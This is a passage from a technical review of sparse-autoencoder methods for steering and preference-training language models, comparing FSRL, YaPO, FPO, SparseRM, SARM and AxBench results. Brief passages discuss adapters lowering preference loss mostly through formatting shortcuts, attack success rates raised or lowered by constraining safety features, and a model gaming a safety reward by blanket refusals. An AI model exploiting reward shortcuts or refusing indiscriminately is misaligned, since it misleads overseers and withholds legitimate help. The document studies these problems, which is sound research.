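where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. DPO adds up log-ratios over the whole answer, while SimPO averages log-probabilities per token, so an answer gains nothing from its length alone. SimPO also asks for a margin $\gamma$ between the two answers, and it drops the starting model from the formula. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains the attraction: the training reward ranks answers in the same order as the likelihood the model uses to write, and under DPO these two rankings often disagree.

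Ferrao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 5. With these settings, a model that gave both answers in every triple the same average log-probability would have a loss of $\ln(1+e^5) \approx 5.01$. The unsteered 2B model had a higher loss, 6.99, so it must have given the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the preferred one in at least some triples.

Ferrao and colleagues also tried static steering with vectors computed from 1,000 triples. A dense vector at its best strength brought the loss to 5.64, and a vector computed in the SAE's feature space brought it to 5.39. Neither reached the level of indifference, whereas FSRL reached 2.58. They conclude that a single vector has too little capacity for preferences as varied as those in UltraFeedback. That is a reasonable reading of the losses, though the loss turned out to be a poor guide to the answers.

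Ferrao and colleagues chose layer 12 on the 2B model by training adapters at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 and comparing their losses. As a check that needed less compute, they trained linear classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers by their activations. Accuracy was 54.75% at layer 12, 54% at layer 6 and 49.5% at layer 24. They read this as independent support for layer 12, but the test set had only 200 examples. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the differences between layers, and between any layer and guessing, could be due to chance.

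### How light is the adapter?

Ferrao and colleagues call the adapter lightweight. It has one row of weights for each SAE feature and one column for each number in the residual stream, plus a bias per feature. With 65,536 features and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, that makes

$$65{,}536 \times 2{,}304 + 65{,}536 \approx 151 \text{ million}$$

trainable parameters for the 2B model, or roughly 6% of the model's own size. For the 9B model they used a narrower SAE with 16,384 features. The stream there has 3,584 numbers, and the adapter comes to about 59 million parameters, well under 1% of the model. So the larger model has the smaller adapter, and its size depends mostly on which SAE happens to be available.

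On the 2B model, an epoch of adapter training took about 50 minutes and used 52 GB of memory on a single GH200 processor. Full SimPO training took an hour and 45 minutes and used 93 GB. The adapter needs about half the time and memory of full fine-tuning, which is modest compared with what other small add-ons save.

The usual small add-on is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$ from two thin matrices. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can act. Ferrao and colleagues argue that FSRL amounts to a LoRA update that varies with the input. Take a region of activations in which the same $k$ features stay above the threshold. Inside it, the soft threshold only subtracts or adds a constant, so the whole edit is linear apart from a constant term:

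$$\mathbf{h} \;\mapsto\; (I + A)\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c}, \qquad A = W_{\text{dec}}\,M\,W_a,$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each edited feature and a 0 elsewhere. A later matrix $W$ that reads the activation then computes $(W + WA)\mathbf{h} + W\mathbf{c}$, exactly as if someone had added $WA$ to its weights. Since $M$ has $k$ ones, the rank of $A$ is at most $k$.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the adapter raises one feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8), by an amount equal to the first coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$. Then

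$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank one. With 95 edited features in a stream of 2,304 numbers, the update is low-rank in earnest. At another token the adapter may edit a different set, which gives a different $A$, so no single LoRA correction need reproduce the adapter's behaviour.

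The argument is sound as a description, but Ferrao and colleagues also use it to make a claim about what FSRL can do. LoRA can turn a model into any other model of the same architecture if the rank is high enough, and they claim that FSRL can do the same because its updates are a subset of LoRA's. That doesn't follow, because a subset of the updates can't necessarily do everything the full set can. FSRL acts at one layer, leaves everything below that layer unchanged, and uses one shared $A$ in the corrections to all the matrices that read the edited activation. The proof for LoRA also assumes a network without residual connections, which transformers have. Ferrao and colleagues list the single layer as a limitation, since full fine-tuning distributes its effects through the whole model.

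The comparison also shows how many more weights readable edits require. A plain linear correction of rank 95 to the layer-12 activation needs 2 × 95 × 2,304 weights, or about 440,000. The adapter has about 345 times as many because it must be able to edit any of 65,536 features.

### Low loss, unreadable text

The table gives the results for the current adapter. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, scored as the percentage solved.

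| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss, full SimPO training | 2.19 | 2.74 |
| Preference loss, FSRL | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| GSM8K, unsteered | 53.15 | 75.73 |
| GSM8K, FSRL | 7.05 | 0.00 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, unsteered | 8.48 | 34.71 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, FSRL | 0.98 | 0.20 |

On the 9B model, the adapter reached a lower loss than full SimPO training, but the steered model lost almost every AlpacaEval comparison and solved no maths problems. An appendix to the paper describes FSRL's performance as comparable to fine-tuning, which is true only of the loss.

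In the sample outputs, the steered 2B model was asked which famous actors started on Broadway. It ran its words together, put bold markers and underscores throughout the list, switched to Korean or Japanese characters in places and invented names. Ferrao and colleagues call the result nearly illegible.

A model can reach a low SimPO loss while giving the chosen answers very little probability, because the loss depends only on the gap between the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer and that of the rejected one. If every triple had the same gap, a loss of 2.58 would mean that chosen answers score about 0.25 higher than rejected ones. Averages of −1.0 and −1.25 give that gap, and so do averages of −6.0 and −6.25. In the first case, the model gives a typical token of the chosen answer a probability of about 37%. In the second, it gives that token about 0.25%, so it nearly always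 writes something else when it generates its own answers. DPO's loss also depends only on a difference, but it measures each answer against the starting model.

Training also applies the edits only while the model processes well-formed answers by other models. Once a steered model generates one odd token, it has to continue from text unlike anything in the training data, and errors can build up. The benchmark results are consistent with this explanation. The version of TruthfulQA used here compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, and the steered 2B model scored 56.10 on it, against 55.75 without steering. Scores collapsed on GSM8K and AlpacaEval, which require the model to generate its own answers. The GSM8K score of zero may overstate the loss of mathematical ability, since a scoring program can't find the final number in garbled text.

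Ferrao and colleagues suspect the cause is SimPO's lack of a KL penalty, the term that keeps a model near its starting point in RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that without a reference model to anchor it, a model trained with SimPO can collapse or drift more easily, particularly when training is aggressive.

The hypothesis is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Meng, Xia and Chen also trained without the penalty and report that *SimPO* consistently outperformed earlier methods. As Ferrao and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper, a very low learning rate normally keeps a SimPO-trained model near its starting point. They used $2\times10^{-7}$ for full training of the 2B model and $5\times10^{-5}$ for the adapter, which is 250 times higher, and trained the adapter for ten epochs. Learning rates for such different sets of weights aren't strictly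 comparable, but this is still aggressive training. Ferrao and colleagues had expected the penalty on the size of the edits to stabilise it.

Full SimPO training also damaged the 2B model's maths, leaving it with a GSM8K score of 4.40 in the earlier version of the paper, so the damage is not unique to feature edits. The second adapter design, which edited 360 features, reached a loss of 2.60 while keeping GSM8K at 44.05. Its loss was almost the same as the current design's, but its maths score was six times higher. The two designs differ in their SAEs and in the floor at zero, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause, but it does show that a steered model can reach a low preference loss and still do arithmetic. Retraining the current adapter with DPO, or with an explicit KL penalty, would test the hypothesis directly.

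The FSRL scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, can't show whether feature edits preserve knowledge. Ferrao and colleagues report about 30% for the unsteered 2B model and 34% for the 9B one, where guessing among four options would give 25%. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.58% and 72.35% for the same two models, using the chat template (the standard markup around a user's message). The models knew the same facts in both papers, so the low baselines almost certainly come from the question format or the way answers were extracted. In the earlier version of the FSRL paper, full SimPO training raised the 2B model from 30.14% to 50.28%, still below the untrained model's score in *YaPO*. Preference training is very unlikely to have taught the model that many facts. More likely, the model got better at giving answers in the expected form. Ferrao and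 colleagues draw no strong conclusion from their MMLU scores.

### Style features and alignment features

Even a model that fails as an assistant could be useful for research if its feature edits show what the preference data reward. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to sort the SAE's features into two overlapping groups, "style" and "alignment", based on a short, automatically generated description of each feature. The classification cost about $20 in total. Style covers punctuation, capital letters, spacing, lists, headings, length and tone. Alignment covers ethics, honesty, flattery, harm, refusal, power-seeking and similar concepts.

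The earlier version of the paper counted edits. Style features made up 24.4% of the features active in the SAE while the model read a prompt and its chosen answer, and the adapter raised that share to roughly 25.1%, a relative increase of about 3%. It lowered the share of alignment features from 17.6% to about 15.9%. These shifts are small, and a count doesn't show which edits matter.

The current version adds a causal test. Ferrao and colleagues disabled the edits to one group of features at a time, measured how much the preference loss rose, and divided the rise by the number of features in the group. On the 2B model, the rise per feature was about 37 times as large for style features as for alignment features. On the 9B model, the ratio was nearly 6 according to the main text and 4.83 according to an appendix. They read this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to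 lose its value once it becomes a target. Annotators and reward models use good presentation as a stand-in for good answers, so efficient optimisation favours presentation.

The ratio's accuracy depends on the classifier's labels. To check them, one of the researchers labelled 300 features per group by hand for each model, without seeing the classifier's labels. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

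| | Agreement, alignment | Agreement, style |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.448 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.548 | 0.461 |

The human accepted only 27 of the 49 features that the classifier called alignment-related on the 2B model. Ferrao and colleagues calculated how much such false positives could inflate the result if, in the worst case, every wrongly included feature has no effect and only dilutes its group's average. Correcting for this lowers the ratios to 21.7 and 3.1, so style features still matter more.

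The correction doesn't account for how often each feature is active. A feature for commas or line breaks is active in almost any text, while one for deception is rarely active, so disabling the comma feature changes far more tokens. On the 2B model, the style features accounted for 46% to 53% of all SAE activation on three benchmarks, compared with 16% to 21% on the 9B model. The ratio is also much larger on the 2B model. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but some of the 37-fold gap may exist because punctuation is so common. Dividing the rise in loss by how often the features are active, instead of by their number, would separate the two explanations.

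Ferrao and colleagues then retrained both adapters without access to the style features. On the 2B model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 3.90 and GSM8K fell further, from 7.05 to 1.97, but TruthfulQA improved from 56.10 to 60.13. On the 9B model, GSM8K recovered from 0.00 to 18.57, still far below the unsteered 75.73, and TruthfulQA barely changed. Their explanation is that the smaller model mixes style with everything else in the same features, so an adapter can do little without them. In the larger model, they argue, the style features are more separate, and boosting them mostly adds noise.

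This explanation is reasonable, but the two experiments differ in more than model size. The 9B adapter used an SAE a quarter as wide and a penalty on edits ten times weaker. The classifier also missed 44 of the 67 style features in the human-labelled sample for the 9B model, so the "without style features" condition probably removed only about a third of them.

The retrained 2B adapter's sample answers are easier to read, with most of the spaces back and a livelier tone than the unsteered model's. In the original adapter's answers to questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s, the five most strongly steered features were the same, starting with one labelled as legal terminology. Ferrao and colleagues call this a universal formatting mask. The adapter can compute a new edit for every token, but its largest edits were much the same in these three answers.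 The features' labels also suggest legal and mathematical writing, which doesn't fit the questions.

Whether the style finding applies to ordinary preference training depends on whether full fine-tuning lowers the loss in the same way. The evidence is mixed. Both methods destroyed the 2B model's arithmetic, but full training raised its TruthfulQA score to 61.35, while the adapter achieved that improvement only after its style features were removed. Chatbot Arena rankings shift noticeably once the analysis controls for length and formatting, which gives Ferrao and colleagues some outside support. For now the experiment shows that, on UltraFeedback, an adapter at one layer can lower the SimPO loss mostly through features with formatting labels. This result helps explain the data and the loss, and a developer could use it to look for similar shortcuts in a fully trained model.

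### One learned vector for each culture

*YaPO* (Yet another Policy Optimization) also learns feature edits from preference triples, but with far fewer trainable parameters. Bounhar and colleagues train a single vector $\mathbf{v}$ with one entry per SAE feature, about 65,000 for Gemma-2-2B and 131,000 for Gemma-2-9B. YaPO adds $\mathbf{v}$ to the feature activations at every token, sets negative results to zero and keeps the reconstruction error. Because this steering is static, $\mathbf{v}$ is a complete record of the edit.

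The training objective comes from BiPO, an earlier method that learns a dense steering vector from preferences. In words, the vector should make chosen answers more likely when added and rejected answers more likely when subtracted. For a random sign $d$ of +1 or −1, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x;\, d\mathbf{v})}{\pi(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x;\, d\mathbf{v})}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

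Bounhar and colleagues call YaPO reference-free, and it needs no second copy of the model. But unlike SimPO, it still compares against a reference, because the unsteered model appears in both denominators of its loss, where DPO has its starting model.

A learned sparse vector acts largely like a dense one. An entry that raises a feature adds the same amount of the same direction at every token, so the positive entries together decode to a fixed dense vector. Only the negative entries have effects that depend on the token, because they can't lower a feature below zero. Any advantage over BiPO must come from this limit, or from training being easier with tens of thousands of parameters than with 2,304.

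YaPO trained faster than BiPO. Its loss dropped below 0.1 in under 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues credit the SAE's cleaner separation of concepts, but they did not compare the SAE with a random set of 65,000 directions. That comparison would show how much of the speed comes from having more parameters.

Their main task is cultural adaptation. They wrote questions on 52 everyday topics, such as breakfast, greetings and mourning, for 15 cultural settings in five languages. They used Gemini, a Google model, to generate answers for each country, then filtered the answers. For example, if a user asks what families eat for dessert after lunch, the answer should be cookies or ice cream for an American and crumble with custard for a Briton. Half of the questions name the country, and the other half require the model to infer it from dialect and context.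 The table shows results on Gemma-2-2B with both kinds of question mixed. Multiple-choice scores are percentages, and a language model scored the written answers on a ten-point scale.

| Language | Choice: unsteered | Choice: BiPO | Choice: YaPO | Written: unsteered | Written: BiPO | Written: YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
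| Portuguese | 24.1 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 32.3 | 56.8 | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

YaPO beat BiPO at multiple choice in every language, by as much as 24.5 points in Hindi. The Arabic gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among five options would be right about 20% of the time. On written answers, BiPO was ahead in three of the five languages, and YaPO did slightly worse in English than no steering. Learning from fixed answers improved the model's choices between fixed answers more reliably than its writing. The same was true of FSRL, where the difference was much larger.

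Bounhar and colleagues also combine the scores for questions with and without a named country into one measure. On written answers, YaPO ranks first overall on this measure, at 2.22 against 2.05. The combined figures are hard to reconcile with the separate scores, which are the safer guide. In English, the combined measure clearly favours YaPO, although the judge gave BiPO higher marks on both kinds of question.

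On four behaviours from BiPO's tests, including hallucination and power-seeking, YaPO averaged 1.76 on a four-point scale where higher means more of the behaviour. BiPO averaged 1.68 and the unsteered model 1.65, but a simple mean-difference vector scored highest, at 1.90. Bounhar and colleagues found that accuracy with such vectors often collapsed once the steering strength passed about 0.5, while YaPO remained stable at strengths of 1.5 or 2.

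Neither learned method hurt general knowledge. With the cultural vectors applied, the 2B model's MMLU score stayed within about 0.6 points of its unsteered 57.58%. This fits the idea that anchoring to the unsteered model prevents the kind of drift that ruined FSRL's answers. But a single vector for one country's customs can also do much less damage than an adapter with 151 million parameters.

YaPO's advantage over dense steering shrank on the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, which Bounhar and colleagues tested only in Arabic. BiPO scored higher on multiple choice (26.5% to YaPO's 25.6%), while YaPO scored higher on written answers (5.67 to 5.60). The highest score for written answers, 5.94, came from a simpler method that averages SAE activations over contrasting examples, without preference optimisation. Bounhar and colleagues had tuned the settings for that method but, for lack of computing time,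 kept those for YaPO and BiPO fixed.

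## The case for keeping weight training and adding features to it

FSRL and YaPO learn their edits from preference triples, but those edits have to be applied every time the model runs. Other researchers let preference training change the weights as usual and use an SAE to improve one part of the process. On this view, preference training already produces good assistants, and its faults can be repaired separately. For example, keeping the model close to its starting point can take a lot of memory. A reward model usually needs many labelled triples, and it returns a number without reasons.

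*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) addresses the memory problem with Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), which limits how far training may move the model's features. To reduce the need for labels, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a very small reward model on feature directions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model whose score is a sum over features.

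| Method | What training changes | What the SAE contributes | Preference data | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | The language model | A limit on how far features may move | UltraFeedback triples | Win rates against other trained models |
| SparseRM | A small reward head, then the language model through DPO | 256 directions for the head to read | About 1,000 labelled triples per task, plus pairs the model writes itself | Accuracy at telling better answers from worse |
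| SARM | The lower half of a language model, with a linear head, as a reward model | The features that add up to the reward | About 80,000 triples | Score on a reward-model benchmark |

### Constraining features instead of token probabilities

DPO compares the model's probabilities for both answers with the starting model's, but its loss doesn't directly limit how far the model's output may drift. Token-level DPO (TDPO) adds such a limit. At every position in an answer, it uses KL divergence to measure how much the current model's predicted probabilities differ from the starting model's. Each prediction covers the whole vocabulary, so a text of 1,024 tokens involves about 262 million probabilities in Gemma-2.

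FPO compares a few features instead. For each answer, it averages every feature's activation over the tokens, in both the starting model and the current one. It then takes the mean squared difference over the $k$ features that are strongest in either model:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\big(\bar c_{\theta,i} - \bar c_{\text{ref},i}\big)^2.$$

The loss for one triple is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right] - \alpha\beta\big[D(x,y^-) - D(x,y^+)\big]\right).$$

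The first bracket is DPO with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length, and the second is the constraint. Training treats $D(x,y^+)$ as a constant, so the constraint holds features in place only on rejected answers.

Suppose two features average (4, 1) on a rejected answer in the starting model and (2, 1) in the current one. Then $D(x,y^-)$, the mean squared difference, is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If $D(x,y^+)$ is 0.5, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5 and 0.1, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments, the constraint subtracts 0.075 from the margin. The preference term can be much smaller than this, because the log-ratios are divided by answer length. Log-ratios of +2 and −1 over answers of 200 tokens give a margin of 0.3 under DPO, but only 0.0015 here. With margins this small, DPO's extra weight on triples that the model orders wrongly almost disappears. SimPO also divides by length, but it had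 a larger $\beta$ of 2 in the same experiments.

A program can compute the starting model's log-probabilities and feature averages once and store them, so the starting model doesn't have to stay in memory during training. This saves memory but not total computation, because the starting model still has to process every triple. FPO used 17.6% less GPU memory than TDPO-2, the stronger version of TDPO, and about as much as SimPO. Yin and colleagues rate plain DPO as equally efficient to FPO.

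Shrinking the squared differences between features provably lowers an upper bound on the KL divergence, if the SAE reconstructs activations accurately and the comparison is made token by token. FPO instead averages over tokens first. If a feature rises by 3 at one token and falls by 3 at another, the average stays the same and the constraint has no effect, even though the predictions at both tokens may have changed. Still, the feature differences and the KL divergence moved together in a check on 32 sets of answers.

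Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on dialogues, then trained each on UltraFeedback with FPO and with competing methods. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons FPO won, with AlpacaEval results corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical requests.

| FPO against | AlpacaEval, 2B | Arena-Hard, 2B | AlpacaEval, 9B | Arena-Hard, 9B |
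|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dialogues only | 54.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 |

The FPO abstract claims an improvement of more than 5 points over state-of-the-art baselines. The only win rate more than 5 points above 50% is an uncorrected 55.1% against the model without preference training. Against DPO, the corrected advantage is at most 1.7 points, and the sampling error on 805 instructions can be about that large. FPO probably performs about as well as the other methods, so it is still attractive to someone who wants TDPO-2's control with less memory.

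SimPO with an ordinary KL penalty did about as well as FPO. Its win rate was slightly lower before correction (50.8% against 51.8%) and slightly higher after it (50.6% against 50.2%). SimPO without a penalty also remained competitive on the data that FSRL used, so the missing penalty is unlikely to be the only reason FSRL's answers deteriorated.

Unlike a KL penalty, features let a developer choose what to constrain. When Yin and colleagues constrained French-related features, the trained model answered in French 3% of the time, compared with 80% without the constraint, while German and Italian were affected less. Constraining features for harmful content lowered the success rate of attacks from 30% to 5%, and constraining safety features raised it to 80%. A developer could use this to stop training from strengthening a particular behaviour. But holding a feature in place should only keep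 a behaviour near its level before training, and without the starting model's rates it is unclear whether that happened. Constraining features for positive sentiment cut positive outputs from 65% to 5%, which looks more like suppression.

Adding constraints at more layers can make training less effective. The 2B model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 64.1% of triples with an SAE at the last layer alone, but in only 51.4% with SAEs at the first, middle and last layers. With all three SAEs, the model had therefore learned almost nothing about the preferences.

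### A small reward head on selected directions

Much like DSPA, SparseRM starts by counting how often each feature is active. Liu and colleagues run the language model on each prompt with its chosen answer, then with its rejected one, and record which features are active at the last token. They keep the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. To score a new answer, SparseRM takes the inner product of the last token's activation with each of the 256 decoder directions, and a small network with 512 hidden units turns the results into a reward. The network has about 131,000 weights (256 × 512). The competing LoRA reward models have between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters on Gemma-2-9B.

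The inner product with a feature's direction can be nonzero even when the feature is inactive. In the toy model with the activation (3.1, 1.1), the second feature was inactive, but the inner product with its direction (0, 1) is 1.1. SparseRM therefore picks up anything else that lies along a direction, which makes its inputs harder to interpret but more useful. Liu and colleagues compared several inputs for the reward head on Gemma-2-9B, using two sets of safety questions and TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of test triples in which the chosen answer received the higher reward.

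| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Selected SAE directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The SAE's directions beat random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but using the whole activation without an SAE works as well as the SAE's directions or slightly better. SparseRM trains few weights mostly because it leaves the language model frozen. A head of the same width on the whole activation would have about 1.8 million weights, still a small fraction of the number the LoRA models train.

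The case for the SAE is stronger in the next stage, where the reward model filters training data. The language model writes two answers to each question, one meant to be correct and one meant to be wrong. SparseRM discards the pair if the answer meant to be correct gets the lower reward, and DPO trains on the rest. Liu and colleagues ran five rounds of this and kept the best checkpoint. Filtering with SparseRM raised accuracy on SafeRLHF from 73.4% to 79.5% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.1% to 79.9% for the 9B model. Reward models with hundreds of times as many trainable parameters gave similar results.

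The head that used the whole activation did worse as a filter, with 78.7% on SafeRLHF for the 9B model. Liu and colleagues argue that the model's own answers differ from the labelled ones, and that the selected directions are less sensitive to the difference. That may be right, but the standard error is about 1.3 points with 1,000 test examples. They also didn't try random directions as a filter, so the benefit could come from using 256 numbers instead of 3,584.

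These scores all measure whether the trained model assigns a higher probability to the better of two prewritten answers. As with FSRL, they don't show how well the model writes its own answers.

The filtered pairs may also teach something other than safety. Liu and colleagues' prompt for the Red-Teaming data includes two example pairs in which the good answer is a long, polite refusal and the bad one is a four-word refusal. A model that imitates them will write pairs that differ in fullness as well as safety, and a filter that favours fuller answers would keep those pairs. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* when they trained an SAE on high- and low-reward stretches of reasoning. The features that distinguished the two mostly tracked whether the solution was complete, and an SAE trained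 without the reward did not separate the two at all.

### A reward that adds up feature by feature

SparseRM passes its inputs through a hidden layer, so no single direction has a fixed effect on the score. SARM's reward is a plain weighted sum of feature activations $z_i$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues train an SAE at the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence, because they want features that describe a passage rather than a word. They then discard the layers above the SAE, freeze its encoder, and train the layers below it together with the weights $w_i$ on about 80,000 preference triples. Training the SAE took 40 GPU-hours on consumer-grade cards, and training the reward model took another 40 on A100s.

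GPT-4o labelled the features from the texts that activate them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801, and one for harmful advice has a weight of −0.000877. If an answer activates them at 10 and 5, they contribute about +0.0080 and −0.0044 to its reward. Doubling the second weight changes its contribution to −0.0088 and doesn't affect answers in which that feature is inactive. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of edit by rescaling the weight of one safety-related feature. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed.

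SARM computes its score from the features alone, so the list of contributions is complete. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) also divides a reward by SAE features, but it works on existing reward models, and the SAE's reconstruction error leaves a small part of the reward unexplained. SARM's score has no unexplained part, but it ignores whatever its encoder misses.

A complete list of features can still be hard to understand. In the version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, up to 192 features are active for each answer. The texts that activate one feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions, so its positive weight may partly reward a polite ending. Training the lower layers can also change what activates a feature, so Zhang and colleagues collect these texts from the finished reward model instead of relying on labels from the original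 SAE.

Readability did not lower SARM's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones. SARM scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 72.2. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. Zhang and colleagues did not compare SARM with an ordinary reward head on the same half-model and the same data. They also did not train a language model with SARM's rewards, so their claim of superior alignment performance applies to scoring answers, not to an assistant's behaviour.

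SARM could still be useful before training starts. Ferrao and colleagues found that much of the reduction in preference loss came from formatting features. If a reward model is also biased toward formatting, a developer could find and reduce that bias before a language model learns to exploit it. *SteerRM* (2026) applies this idea to existing reward models. It uses pairs of answers that differ in format or style to find format features, then suppresses them without retraining.

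### What weight training keeps and what it gives up

Weight training can change every layer, while DSPA and FSRL edit only one. It can also teach a model something for which the SAE has no feature. Feature steering cannot target a concept missing from the SAE, whereas under FPO the same gap leaves part of the model unconstrained. *Control Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 method that learns which feature to steer at each token, is also limited to the features in the SAE, and its steering adds 8–9% overhead when the model runs.

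A model trained with FPO or SparseRM runs without an SAE. So does a model trained with SAEPO (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer method for maths and coding problems where a program can check the final answer. Ordinary training on such problems gives every token in a correct solution the same credit. SAEPO gives more credit to tokens whose features resemble those in correct attempts at the same problem than to tokens whose features resemble those in wrong ones. Average scores rose by up to 6.63% in maths and 5.57% in coding. This extends the case for using features in training to tasks that need no preference triples, although FPO, SparseRM and SARM still depend on them.

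The main loss from weight training is the ability to undo a change. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that steering is reversible, and a user of DSPA can weaken or stop the edits for a single request. To reverse FPO, a developer has to restore the old weights, which removes everything the model learned in that training. Changing a weight in SARM alters future rewards, but it does not change a language model that has already trained on the old ones.

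Using features during training also reveals less about the finished model. FPO shows which features the constraint held back, and SARM shows why an answer earned its reward, but neither shows how the language model changed in response. A model might earn a better safety reward by recognising dangerous requests or by refusing anything that contains an alarming word, and SARM's weights would be the same in both cases. To look for such changes, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) had to train separate probes and SAEs for already preference-trained models.

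Steering leaves a list of its edits, but DSPA performed worse than DPO on the two larger models it was tested on. FPO matched or beat DPO on both Gemma models. The two results come from different starting models and judges, and the FPO, SparseRM and SARM papers do not compare their methods with feature steering.

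## The case that sparse features are not needed

A dense steering vector is as reversible as a feature edit, and it doesn't require training an SAE. If dense vectors steer as well as SAE features do, using an SAE doesn't improve the answers. DSPA might then still be worth using because its labelled edits record what changed.

### Steering towards named concepts

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from a public list of automatically generated labels for SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Each steering method then had to make the model include the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to AlpacaEval instructions.

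A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer that leaves out the concept scores zero, even if it is fluent and relevant. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. The table gives some of the average scores.

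| Method | What it does | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | All four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns a low-rank edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Learns a low-rank change to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detecting and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
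| Mean difference | Subtracts average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the labelled feature's direction | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting won by a wide margin on the larger model. The SAE feature lost even to the mean difference, the simplest dense vector, though by a modest margin, with the mean difference winning 58.7% of their direct comparisons. Not every dense vector was better than the SAE feature. One that Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent to make the 72 example answers more likely averaged 0.026.

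AxBench tests steering towards named concepts, not preference alignment. Its judge never compares a better answer with a worse one, and an answer about tax law gains points for mentioning a bridge if that is the target concept. Its SAE method is also the simplest form of feature steering. It adds one decoder direction to every activation, whatever the prompt, whereas DSPA only ablates features. The benchmark therefore shows that a labelled SAE feature is a poor source of directions for inserting a concept, but it provides little evidence about whether a set of ablations can improve answers.

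The labels account for some of the SAE's poor result. Wu and colleagues point out that automatic labelling favours word-level descriptions and misses more abstract ones. When a label is wrong, the SAE has to produce a concept its feature doesn't represent, while the other trained methods learn from 72 answers written to fit the label.

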